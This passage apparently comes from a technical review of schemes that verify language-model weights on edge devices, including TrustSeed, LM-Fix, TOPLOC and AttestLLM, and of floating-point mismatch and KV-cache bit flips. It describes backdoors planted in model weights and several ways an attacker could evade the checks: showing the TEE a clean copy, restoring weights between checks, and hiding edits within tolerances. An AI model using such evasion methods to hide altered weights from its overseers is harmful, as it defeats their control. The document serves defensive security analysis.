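New seeds and tokens don't help, because the share is 1 in every round. These matrices are also a plausible place for a backdoor, since they determine which earlier words the model takes into account. Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around HASHTAG by fine-tuning only the weights it doesn't protect, and the same objection applies here. Nobody has shown how well a backdoor confined to these matrices would work.

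Whether a device has this gap depends on how its software prepares the input. GPT-2's software normally adds nothing to a single token. RoBERTa's adds a marker at each end, and Llama's adds one at the start, so the last token can attend to another token and the attention scores matter again. If TrustSeed's single token passed through that software, the gap would affect only the two GPT-2 models tested.

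Using a longer random input closes the gap on any model, and the experiments on LM-Fix suggest this takes little extra time. With ten tokens, Tahmasivand and colleagues detected between 66% and 97% of random flips, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, detection rose from 18.9% with one token to 69.1% with ten, while the extra time per reply rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. Flips in the query and key matrices can account for only a small part of that increase in detection, and most of it probably came from flips in low-order bits. TrustSeed's 70% is higher than LM-Fix's one-token figures, probably because its experiments flipped only top bits.

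The verifier could generate a 200-token input from the seed, so it wouldn't even need to send a longer message.

### How hard the response is to guess

TrustSeed's secret weight changes are meant to make the correct response unpredictable. To find how many are needed, Alsharkawy and colleagues altered between 100 and 2,000 weights and counted how many output bits differed from the unaltered model's. Two unrelated outputs would differ in about half their bits. For each number of changes, they tried 1,000 seeds and conservatively kept the lowest result. This minimum was about 25% of the bits with 100 altered weights and about 30% with 700, and it did not rise with further changes.

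They then calculated the entropy of a bit that flips with probability *p* = 0.3:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.88.

An entropy of 1 means a bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 0 means it is certain. The paper concludes that guessing the output is infeasible because the last layer has at least 512 activations even in small models.

The conclusion may well be right, but the calculation doesn't establish it. If the activations are 32-bit numbers, 512 × 32 × 0.88 gives an estimate of about 14,400 bits of entropy. Multiplying this way is valid only if every bit flips independently and with the same probability.

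The bits probably don't all flip equally often. A small change to an activation usually leaves its sign, exponent and leading digits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Suppose 60% of the bits flip half the time and the other 40% never flip. The average flip rate is still 30%, but the entropy is 0.6 per bit instead of 0.88. This pattern could also explain why altering more weights didn't push the average towards 50%.

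Dependence between bits can matter much more. If a single coin toss decides whether 10,000 bits all flip together, each bit looks perfectly random on its own, with an entropy of 1, but an attacker can guess all 10,000 with a probability of one half.

In TrustSeed, anyone who has a clean copy of the model and knows the two secrets, the seed and the token, can compute the whole response. The response therefore cannot contain more entropy than the seed and token together, however many activations the model has. Alsharkawy and colleagues don't give the length of their seed. *ElasticZO* (2025), which describes the similar use of seeds in MeZO, mentions a seed of four bytes, or 32 bits. A random GPT-2 token adds fewer than 16 bits, so with a seed of that length the total would be less than 48 bits, far below 14,400.

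An attacker who blindly guesses a 32-bit seed has only one chance in 4.3 billion of being right in each round, and a wrong guess raises the alarm. But if the attacker learns something that helps to rule out seeds, such as the position of one altered weight, a computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion and keep those that select that position. A 128-bit seed takes up only 12 more bytes and makes this search infeasible, provided that the generator is cryptographically secure. It does not protect against an attacker who can read all the altered weights directly from memory during the round.

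The share of flipped bits is also the wrong measure of protection against prepared answers, because the verifier compares digests and a single wrong bit makes an answer fail. A recorded answer from the clean model therefore fails if the secret changes affect even one bit of the output, and 100 altered weights already affected a quarter of the bits. However, Alsharkawy and colleagues measured this on 200 tokens, and the protocol sends one. About 100 of the 700 altered weights in GPT-2 Medium would fall in the query and key matrices, which have no effect on the output when there is only one token. The remaining 600 should still be more than enough to change it.

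### Where the speed comes from

Alsharkawy and colleagues compared TrustSeed with hashing the whole model using PReFeR. Full hashing was slower in every case.

| Device | Model | Full hashing was slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | RoBERTa | 11 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | GPT-2 Medium | 7 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | RoBERTa | 11.6 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | GPT-2 XL | 30 |
| Desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card | RoBERTa | 41 |
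| Desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card | GPT-2 XL | 127 |

They don't name the TEE used on any of these machines or say whether the times include the work of entering one.

TrustSeed saves time by running on a graphics processor (GPU), which can work on many weights at once. It doesn't save time by reading less, because one inference reads nearly every weight outside the embedding table. Alsharkawy and colleagues attribute the larger speed-up on the desktop to its more powerful GPU.

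A GPU can also read its memory faster than a CPU can, typically at 1 TB per second or more, compared with about 100 GB per second (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*).

For GPT-2 XL, the sequential steps of SHA-256 limit hashing speed more than memory bandwidth does. With 32-bit weights, the model takes up about 6.2 GB, which an ordinary processor could read in 62 milliseconds at 100 GB per second. Hashing it on one core takes about six seconds at the rough speed of 1 GB per second used earlier. On a Jetson board, the processor and GPU share memory, which may be one reason the speed-ups are smaller there.

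A GPU can hash in parallel too. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) divided a model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, had each GPU thread hash one block, and combined the digests in a hash tree. Hashing GPT-2 XL, which has about 760,000 such blocks, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Across several models and hash functions, the best GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

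These speed-ups are of the same order as TrustSeed's, so most of its advantage over full hashing may come from using the GPU rather than from replacing the hash with an inference. It isn't clear which would be faster on a given terminal, because the machines and hash functions differ and Alsharkawy and colleagues didn't compare TrustSeed with a GPU hash. At similar speeds, a hash would be the more thorough check because it detects changes to the query and key matrices and to low-order bits. The verifier also wouldn't need to reproduce any floating-point results.

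Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing relies on trusting the person who runs the check. On a shop terminal, the GPU usually belongs to the normal world, where an attacker could make it hash a clean copy of the weights. TrustSeed's inference has a similar weakness if it runs on the same GPU. However, TrustSeed uses the inference software already on the device, so it needs no special hashing program for the GPU. This could make it practical on a phone whose AI accelerator can run a model but cannot compute SHA-256. Like LM-Fix, it may also reveal faults in the processor's arithmetic.

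### Larger models and later work

The largest model in the TrustSeed experiments was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights. The speed-up may hold for an eight-billion-weight model, because hashing time and one-token inference time both grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The detection rate is less likely to hold. In the LM-Fix experiments, a single token revealed 47.6% of random flips in a 32-bit Llama 3.2 1B, but only 18.9% in a 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B and 9.6% in an 8-bit QwQ 30B. Formats with fewer bits round more coarsely, so small changes disappear more easily. A single token would also leave more of a mixture-of-experts model unchecked than LM-Fix's longer text does, because it passes through only a few of the experts in each layer.

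No independent replication or direct successor of TrustSeed appears to have come out by early October 2026. *SILK* (2026) checks a language model's weights differently, by embedding check values in 4-bit weights and using special hardware to authenticate the weights as they stream in for inference. This raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average and needed extra data equal to 0.2% of the weights. The design needs no separate test input, but it requires a new circuit in the chip, so a company could not add it to terminals already in its shops.

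## Comparing floating-point results from two machines

TrustSeed's digests match only if the terminal and the verifier's server compute the same bits. But two machines with identical weights can produce slightly different activations from the same input, and the verifier would then reject a terminal that nobody had tampered with.

### Why the order of addition matters

Because the processor rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, and a result exactly halfway between two values rounds to the one whose last bit is 0. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and the same three numbers can have two different sums:

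(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Formats with more digits have smaller rounding errors, but the order of operations can still change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) trace most errors in BF16 transformers to large numbers that nearly cancel. Adding them in one order gives exactly zero, while another order leaves a small remainder.

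### What changes the order

To compute one output of a weight matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, a processor typically multiplies each of 4,096 weights by its corresponding activation and adds up the products. A GPU divides this sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. The program that does this is called a kernel, and different kernels divide the sum differently.

The choice of kernel often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the machine processes together. With only one request, a kernel may split each sum into more pieces to use the whole GPU. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that changes in batch size are the main reason servers give varying answers, on ordinary processors as well as GPUs. A typical pass through a language model contains no additions that depend on the order in which threads finish, although randomness in that order had been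 a common explanation for the variation.

A terminal that serves one customer at a time should get the same bits every time it runs the same input, as long as its software stays the same. A server with a different GPU may still get different bits, because chips handle precision differently and need different kernels. A new version of the GPU libraries can also bring new kernels, and splitting a model across several GPUs changes the order of operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that process a token can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

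### How much unaltered models differ

Thinking Machines ran the same input 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and compares results from A100 and H200 data-centre cards, using one or four cards at a time and two inference programs. With the same random seed, more than 98% of tokens matched on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

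Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, similarly found that numerical noise could change about 2% of tokens. If these tokens are spread independently, a 200-token reply has a 98% chance of containing at least one. About 0.1% of correctly generated tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B also received the worst possible suspicion score. A rule that rejected any reply with such a token would reject about 39% of correct 500-token replies. (The paper gives the false-alarm rate of its complete detector as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.)

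Activations differ more often than tokens, because a small change in the scores rarely changes which token scores highest. Ong and colleagues generated text with Llama 3.1 8B one token at a time, then recomputed the activations for the whole text at once. At the 2,048th token, 8.5% of the final activations had a different exponent in the two runs, but only 0.8% of the 64 largest did.

TOPLOC therefore records only large activations. After every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest final activations and packs their positions and values into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker recomputes the activations and counts how many exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it measures how many steps apart the mantissas are, out of the 128 steps that BF16 allows. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 steps or a median above 8.

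The table shows the worst results that Ong and colleagues found with unaltered models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B.

| Generating setup | Checking setup | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Mean mantissa difference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A100 | 16 | 5.06 |
| A100 | RTX 4090 | 18 | 4.68 |
| RTX 4090 | A100 | 16 | 6.30 |
| RTX 4090 | Two RTX 4090s | 20 | 4.03 |
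| FlashAttention kernel | FlashAttention kernel | 28 | 4.64 |

Even two A100s produced different results, probably because one run processed tokens one at a time and the other processed them together. Errors have less chance to build up over TrustSeed's single token, so its activations may agree more closely than these results did.

No unaltered model exceeded the thresholds, so Ong and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0%. But they chose the thresholds after looking at these errors, which makes the result less impressive. Each hardware comparison covered 400 prompts with 16 fingerprints per reply, or 6,400 fingerprints per model. Even if these were all independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 2,100. At that rate, a company that checked 500 terminals once a day could have a false alarm about every four days.

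TOPLOC works well for its original purpose, catching companies that secretly run a different model or add instructions to the prompt. Replacing the model changed at least 125 of the 128 exponents, and adding hidden instructions changed at least 67. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that uses TOPLOC to check work from untrusted machines during a model's training.

### Getting exactly the same bits

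The most direct solution is to use the same hardware and software for both computations. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same. The company could keep a spare terminal of each type in a secure room and compute its reference answers there instead of on a server. Some inference software tests several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest, so the company would have to turn off this testing.

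The company could also record the answers before delivery. LM-Fix does this with one fixed text, but TrustSeed needs a fresh secret seed for every round. A year of daily checks on 500 terminals would require 182,500 answers. At a tenth of a second each, a clean terminal could compute them in about five hours, and the seeds, tokens and digests would take less than 10 MB. The company would have to keep this list secret and replace the unused answers whenever an update changed the kernels.

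Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because adding integers involves no rounding. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so the sum of 4,096 such products is at most about 67 million, which fits in 32 bits, and any order of addition gives the same total. However, 8-bit models usually still use floating-point numbers for their step sizes, attention shares and some other calculations. Those parts would also need to use integers or a fixed order of operations.

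The check could instead compute a checksum of the weights, without producing a meaningful prediction. LM-Fix's repair method already treats the bits of each weight as an integer. A device could multiply each integer by its own random number from the verifier, add the products, and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime *p*. If an attacker had altered any weights before seeing the random numbers, the chance of getting the same remainder would be 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. An attacker with a clean copy of the weights could also compute the checksum, so the TEE would have to make sure that the device used the weights in memory.

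### Allowing a tolerance

If the results cannot match bit for bit, the verifier can accept results that are close enough. It then needs the activations, or a fingerprint like TOPLOC's, because comparing two digests shows only whether the hashed values were equal. For a single token of Llama 3.1 8B, the final activations take only 8 KB in BF16.

Rounding the activations before hashing them does not solve the problem. If the device rounds to one decimal place, 3.049 becomes 3.0 and 3.051 becomes 3.1. Suppose the normal difference between two machines is only a thousandth of the rounding step. Each activation then has about a one in 1,000 chance of falling on different sides of a boundary. The chance that all 4,096 activations round the same way is

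0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.7%.

The rounded digests would therefore still differ in most rounds.

A tolerance can also hide an attack. Suppose unaltered machines differ by up to four BF16 steps in an activation near 3, or about 0.06, so the verifier accepts differences that large. An attacker flips the sign of a weight of 0.02, changing it by 0.04. If this weight multiplies an activation of 1 in the test, the sum falls from 3 to 2.96, which rounds to 2.953. That is three steps from the right answer, so the verifier accepts it, though an exact comparison would have caught the difference. If the attacker's trigger then raises the activation to 50, the same flip lowers the sum by 2.

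TOPLOC's thresholds leave a similar gap. In the last transformer layer, each row of the final matrix feeds one output activation. An attacker could rewrite the rows that feed ten of the 128 recorded activations. Even if normal variation changed another 28 exponents, the total would be 38 mismatches, which TOPLOC accepts. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a replaced model.

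Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the verifier combines all the differences into one score. Unaltered terminals average 10 and altered ones average 16, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Reject scores above | False alarms | Altered terminals missed | False alarms per day, 500 terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 33 |
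| 14 | 2.3% | 16% | 11 |
| 16 | 0.13% | 50% | 0.7 |
| 18 | 0.003% | 84% | 0.02 |

Averaging the scores from several tests reduces both error rates. With 16 independent tests, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, and a verifier using a threshold of 13 is almost never wrong. Detecting smaller alterations takes many more tests. If an alteration raises the average score by only 0.2, the verifier needs 3,600 tests to keep both error rates at about 0.1%. Averaging cannot remove a constant difference between two types of GPU, because it affects every test in the same way.

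Karvonen and colleagues found that allowing for hardware differences can make changes harder to detect. They set their thresholds to allow 1% false alarms, which would mean five a day for 500 terminals each checked once a day. When both machines used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B were enough to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the researchers accepted the full range of results from A100 and H200 cards, their standard score no longer detected that change reliably. A score that gave more weight to rare large differences did better.

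One inference program's results differed from the others' about as much as if the model had stored the keys and values of earlier tokens in 8 bits instead of 16. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main range of acceptable results. A company also has to choose which setups to accept, because each one may widen the range in which an attacker can hide changes.

A more precise number format helps considerably. In FP32, Ong and colleagues found at most one different exponent out of 128, and a mean mantissa difference of at most 180 steps out of 8.4 million. Their FP32 threshold of 256 steps is about 2,600 times tighter than their BF16 threshold, relative to the number of steps in each format. In an earlier example, a flipped last bit changed a sum of 3 by 0.00012, and rounding to BF16 erased the change. In FP32 the same change is 512 steps, well above the normal average difference.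 The company could convert BF16 weights to FP32 exactly for the check, although the calculation would take longer.

### What this means for LM-Fix and TrustSeed

Tahmasivand and colleagues ran all their LM-Fix experiments on one server with an A100, so an exact comparison was reasonable. They suggest that a device could also run the test while it generates a reply. If the software batched the test text with the customer's prompt, the batch size would change, and an unaltered model might fail the test. The device should therefore run the test in its own batch. Adding a tolerance would also avoid these false alarms, but it would lower the detection rates, which depend on an exact match.

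TrustSeed has a bigger problem because the verifier runs on a separate server. Alsharkawy and colleagues state that the same input and weights always give identical activations and outputs. This is true in exact arithmetic and usually true on one machine with fixed software, but it is not generally true between a Jetson board and a server with a different GPU.

The paper doesn't say which machine computed the reference digests, and it gives no tolerance, false-alarm rate, or figure for how often an unaltered device matched the server. If both copies of the model ran on the same machine during the detection tests, their digests would have matched without showing that the protocol works between two machines.

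Adding a tolerance to TrustSeed could only lower its 70% detection rate for single random flips. The flip that wrecked GPT-2 Medium would still be obvious, but BadEdit's backdoor might not be, because it barely affects ordinary text.

A tolerance would also make the secret weight changes less effective, because an answer recorded from the clean model would pass unless the changes moved the output further than normal variation does. Alsharkawy and colleagues measured how many bits changed but not by how much the values changed, so their results don't show whether 700 altered weights would be enough. The company could keep the exact comparison by computing the reference on a spare terminal of the same type. It should first run several thousand rounds on unaltered terminals and count the mismatches.

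## Tying the check to the model that serves users

Even an exact check covers only the weights that the TEE examines, when it examines them. An attacker who controls the normal world can keep a clean model in memory for the TEE to check and serve users an altered one. The attacker can also alter the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next.

### A clean copy for the TEE

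An attacker can easily get a clean copy of the weights. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) copied every weight of three small models out of a Jetson board's memory using ordinary administrator rights and no software exploit. A terminal with 16 GB of memory has room for both the clean and altered copies of a 4 GB model. If memory is short, the attacker can save only the original values of the altered weights. For BadEdit's 31 million changes to GPT2-XL, those values take 62 MB at 16 bits each, and a processor can write them back in a few milliseconds.

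TrustSeed's secret weight changes do not prevent this substitution. If the normal world points the TEE to the clean copy, the TEE changes that copy, runs it and gets the right answer. Alsharkawy and colleagues don't explain how the TEE finds the weights or confirms that the program serving customers uses the same ones. The protocol as described would not stop such an attack, though nobody has published one against TrustSeed.

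A Rowhammer attacker who has not taken over the operating system cannot redirect the TEE to another copy of the model. The flipped bit is in the copy that serves customers, so the TEE can find it, though perhaps too late.

### A flip between two checks

Suppose a terminal generates five tokens per second and the TEE checks the model after every 100 tokens. The timeline leaves out the time the check takes.

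| Time | Tokens generated | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 s | 100 | The model passes a check |
| 20.1 s | 100 | A bit flips |
| 20.1 to 40.0 s | 101 to 200 | The altered model answers customers |
| 40.0 s | 200 | The TEE checks again |

A check of every weight finds the flip at 40 seconds, after customers have read up to 100 tokens from the altered model. If each check has a probability *q* of finding the flip and checks run every *f* tokens, the altered model generates an average of *f*/*q* tokens before the alarm. AttestLLM samples four of Qwen3's 36 layers, so *q* is at most 1/9. With a check every 100 tokens, the average is at least 900 tokens, or three minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking every 200 to 500 tokens in conversations. At 500, the average rises to at least 4,500 tokens, or 15 minutes.

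The device can hold back its text until the next check passes, as LM-Fix does. If the check covers every weight, no text affected by a lasting flip reaches a customer. But a customer may have to wait 20 seconds for the first word, and an attacker who restores the weights at 39.9 seconds still avoids detection.

Checking at random times makes such a restoration harder. Suppose the TEE checks once an hour on average, at unpredictable times, and stops the normal world's processors before it starts reading. An attacker who alters the weights for six minutes a day has a 90% chance of escaping detection on any one day, but only a 5% chance of escaping it for 30 days. The terminal does not have to be online for these checks. In ERASMUS, by Carpent and colleagues, the device stores its measurements securely until the verifier collects them.

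### Response deadlines

A verifier can also detect cheating by setting a deadline, because cheating takes extra work. SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues introduced in 2004, does this on small devices without secure hardware. The verifier sends a random number, and the device computes a checksum of its memory, reading addresses in an order that depends on the number. To hide an alteration, an attacker has to test before each read whether the address was altered and, if so, substitute the original value. Over many thousands of reads, the added tests make the response late.

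This works only if the verifier knows the exact hardware and nobody can write faster checksum code. The device must also not get help from a faster computer, and the delay must exceed normal variations in network timing.

Researchers have challenged several of these assumptions. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* describes two general attacks: one uses a rootkit that builds its malicious behaviour from fragments of the device's existing program, and the other compresses legitimate code to make room for malicious code. It also presents attacks specific to SWATT. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, call software attestation generally vulnerable to network and collusion attacks, in which another machine can help compute the answer. Hu and Jha (2011), in *A TPM-enabled Remote Attestation Protocol*,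 note that earlier work had found SWATT difficult to deploy, and base their protocol on a separate security chip.

TrustSeed has a TEE, so it doesn't depend on timing alone. Alsharkawy and colleagues use a deadline against an attacker who intercepts the secretly changed weights and applies the same changes to a clean copy. They argue that this would take too long and cite SWATT among their sources, but they don't specify a deadline or report testing one.

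The deadline would have to be tight because an attacker could find the 700 changed weights in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the model before and after the change. With 32-bit weights, this means reading about 2.8 GB, which takes 28 milliseconds at 100 GB per second. The delay on a shop's internet connection can vary by more than that, so the TEE would have to time the response with its own clock.

A deadline would not catch an attacker who gave the TEE the clean copy from the start, because that takes no extra time. A deadline is more useful on a terminal with no room for a second model, because loading a clean copy from storage would take about four seconds. Even there, writing back 62 MB would still be quick.

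### Monitoring memory pages

AttestLLM tries to prevent substitution by monitoring memory. Its hypervisor tracks which pages the operating system has allocated to the language model's program, and stops the model if something modifies them. Zhang and colleagues intend this to keep the model serving users the same as the one the TEE checked. The monitoring should also catch an attacker who replaces part of the model or adds an adapter. A trusted timer guards against an attacker who blocks the checks altogether.

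The hypervisor needs a trustworthy operating system to identify which memory pages hold the weights. A compromised operating system could give it the pages of a clean copy while the program reads an altered copy. AttestLLM verifies the operating system's kernel when the device starts, but an attacker might take over the kernel later.

A hypervisor can prevent some changes to the weights even if the operating system is hostile. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that an Arm processor can translate each memory address twice, using one table controlled by the operating system and another controlled by the hypervisor. If the hypervisor's table marks the weights as read-only, even the kernel cannot write to them. The hypervisor also has to restrict devices that write to memory without going through the processor. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the second translation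 slowed ordinary applications by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. But read-only pages don't prove that the program uses them to answer customers.

A Rowhammer flip would probably go unnoticed under either arrangement. This is inferred from how page protection works, as Zhang and colleagues report no test of it. The processor checks permissions and marks a page as modified when a program writes to it. Rowhammer changes the victim's page without writing to it, so the hypervisor gets no signal, and finding the flip requires reading the weights again.

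### Proof of execution

Kiri and colleagues use a proof of execution to connect the check to the answer. The verifier sends a challenge and specifies the program to run. The device's trusted component monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. It then signs a token covering the challenge, the program, its public input and its output. VECODI also ties the result to the intended model, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping a clean copy elsewhere in memory.

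VECODI places the inference program in normal-world memory, but the secure world protects it from other normal-world software while it runs. In tests on a microcontroller, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The result may not carry over to a language model, because the design is for simple processors without virtual memory and the protected area would have to be much larger. VECODI also doesn't cover faults in that area, since Kiri and colleagues exclude fault injection.

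### Running the model inside the TEE

If the whole model runs inside the TEE, the normal world cannot substitute another model without replacing the entire service. But TrustZone has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, so the TEE would have to load a 4 GB model in at least 125 pieces for every token.

Zhang and colleagues measured this approach for comparison with AttestLLM. Generating each token took 472.8% longer on average for 4-bit models and 626.3% longer for 8-bit models. Energy use rose by 87.8% and 247.2%, respectively. At the 4-bit average, a 100-token reply that normally takes 20 seconds would take almost two minutes.

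Newer designs avoid most of this delay by giving the TEE more memory and access to the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip component that speeds up inference. ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. Moon and colleagues report that this added almost no delay and that one image model ran 1.36% faster than without protection. They tested models for detecting objects and understanding text, not large generative models.

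TZ-LLM runs models such as Llama-3-8B inside TrustZone and enlarges the secure memory only when the model needs it. A simple version would add 11.6 seconds before the first token of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, mostly spent freeing and filling 8 GB of memory. TZ-LLM reduces the wait by computing with the first weights while it loads and decrypts later ones. Compared with a similarly optimised program outside TrustZone, it took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

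Running a language model inside a TEE is therefore much more practical than AttestLLM's comparison suggests. TZ-LLM's slowdown after the first token is lower than AttestLLM's own overhead, although the two figures use different baselines.

### Secrecy and integrity

ASGARD and TZ-LLM are both designed to prevent model theft. Their isolation of the model also stops normal-world software from writing to the weights, so Tsiatsikas and colleagues list tampering among the attacks ASGARD addresses. However, this isolation does not prevent memory faults.

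Secure memory can be in the same DRAM chips as ordinary memory. TrustZone blocks the normal world from reading or writing secure addresses, but a normal-world program could flip a bit in a secure row without accessing it, by hammering an adjacent row of its own. This is again a deduction, and the risk depends on the memory layout. TrustZone protects contiguous ranges of addresses, so most secure rows should have only secure neighbours, and a few unused rows at the edges would help. The virtual machines that ASGARD builds on can assign memory page by page, which may put secure and ordinary data closer together.

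Moon and colleagues assume that the attacker works through software and cannot tamper with the hardware, so their evaluation is no evidence that ASGARD would resist a laser or voltage fault. A TEE that runs the model still needs to recheck the weights in its own memory.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. Naskar proposes a circuit that decrypts weights just before they reach the NPU, and estimates from measurements and modelling that it would retain 98.4% of the memory's maximum speed. The circuit has not been made. It decrypts by combining the stored bits with a secret keystream using XOR:

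weight = stored bits ⊕ keystream.

Take the 8-bit weight 5, or 00000101, and the keystream 10110010. The memory stores 10110111. If a fault flips the top bit, the circuit computes

00110111 ⊕ 10110010 = 10000101,

which is −123, exactly as if the weight had been stored without encryption. An attacker who can write to memory and has a clean copy of the weights could even choose the new value, by flipping the stored bits wherever the old and new weights differ. To prevent this, the circuit would also have to verify an authentication code for each piece of data. Naskar's decryption procedure has no such step, and his threat model excludes fault injection.

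### Attacks on the TEE

All these schemes depend on the TEE, which attackers can also target. VoltJockey, a 2019 attack on Intel's SGX, uses software to change the processor's voltage and cause errors in calculations inside the TEE. Comparing the faulty results with correct ones can sometimes reveal a secret key.

In 2025, researchers published several memory-bus attacks, which used inexpensive circuits placed between server processors and their memory modules to observe or redirect encrypted data. Some of the attacks recovered keys used to sign attestation responses. An attacker with such a key can sign the expected digest even if the weights have been altered.

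Those attacks targeted server processors with removable memory modules, and memory soldered inside a phone or terminal is usually harder to reach. But Naskar lists memory-bus probing among the threats to small devices, and basic TrustZone does not encrypt memory. A company can limit the damage by giving each terminal its own key, so that an attacker who steals one key cannot use it to imitate the other terminals.

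AttestLLM has another weakness in a shop. Its protected virtual machine relies on Android's pKVM, which Moon and colleagues note protects against privileged software but not against people with physical access to the hardware.

### What a weight check leaves out

The weights are only part of what determines a model's answers. An attacker can leave them intact and change something else.

| Component | Possible attack | Possible check |
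|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Load a backdoor from a separate file | Hash adapters along with the weights |
| System prompt | Tell the model to recommend a certain brand | Hash the prompt and its formatting |
| Inference code | Change activations or replace the finished answer | Hash the program in memory |
| Cached activations | Alter stored results that later replies reuse | Hash each stored block |

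The first three checks add little work. ASGARD's complete image for running a model, including a small operating system, is 17.4 MB, which a processor core could hash in about 17 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier. The device must hash the program in memory because faults can change code as well as weights. *BitShield*, a 2025 conference paper listed in Security Boulevard's *Session 9B*, is about defending against bit flips in executable neural networks. The owner's reference must also cover settings that affect the output, such as the sampling temperature.

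TrustSeed and LM-Fix run the model, so they may detect faulty code that changes the test result. But a correct result doesn't prove that the inference code is clean, because a malicious program could recognise the test and process it correctly, then treat customers' questions differently.

### Bit flips in the KV cache

A language model generates each new token using the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens. Inference software saves them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If many conversations begin with the same system prompt, called the prefix, the software can also reuse its saved keys and values across conversations.

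Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied bit flips in the KV cache of vLLM, a widely used inference program. vLLM divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and shares one physical copy of each prefix block among all requests that need it. They simulated flips in the values stored in these blocks, using Qwen3-8B in BF16. In 2,400 trials, they tried all 16 bit positions and compared the model's answers before and after each flip.

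Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changed 19.8% of the answers, while flipping the top exponent bit changed 91.9%. Most trials with the top exponent bit produced gibberish, but fewer than 1% did for 13 of the 16 bit positions, so a filter for garbled text would rarely detect flips there. In one example, the model output "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as a label for an atom.

Many of the changes were probably harmless, because the experiment counted an answer as changed if even one token differed. For every bit position except the top exponent bit, the altered answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity score of at least 0.93 out of 1. Yamamoto and Matsuura didn't measure how often a correct answer became wrong. In 60 trials without a flip, every answer matched its earlier version, so ordinary numerical variation doesn't explain the changes.

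A flip affected only requests that shared the damaged prefix. In 120 trials, answers based on a different prefix never changed. The share of altered answers did not decline significantly over 100 successive requests, and vLLM kept the damaged block in its cache throughout.

Yamamoto and Matsuura contrast cache flips with weight corruption, which they describe as affecting all requests uniformly. That description fits general damage but not backdoors or the TFL attack, which change answers only for particular inputs. The more important difference for attestation is that a cache flip leaves the weights intact, so even a perfect hash of the weights would not detect it. TrustSeed would usually miss it too, because its random token wouldn't normally use the damaged block.

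A shop terminal could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it reuses the stored system prompt for every customer, one bit flip in the stored data could affect all of them until the software discards that data.

The proposed defence computes a SHA-256 hash of each prefix block once it is complete and hashes the block again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check detected all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. vLLM generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that Yamamoto and Matsuura attribute to measurement noise. They tested one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. A separate graphics card would have to send the processor about 2.25 MiB for each block checked.

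A bit can still flip in the short time after the processor checks a block and before the GPU reads it, and a new block is unprotected until the software has stored its first hash. The hashing code also runs in the normal world, so an attacker who controls the operating system could alter a block and replace its hash. To prevent this on a shop terminal, the TEE would have to store the hashes and do the comparison.

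These results show what a flip does once it reaches the cache, but not how likely that is. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite CacheTrap, a 2025 attack that used Rowhammer on a single request's temporary cache, but nobody had demonstrated the same on a chosen shared prefix block. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent a proposed patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.
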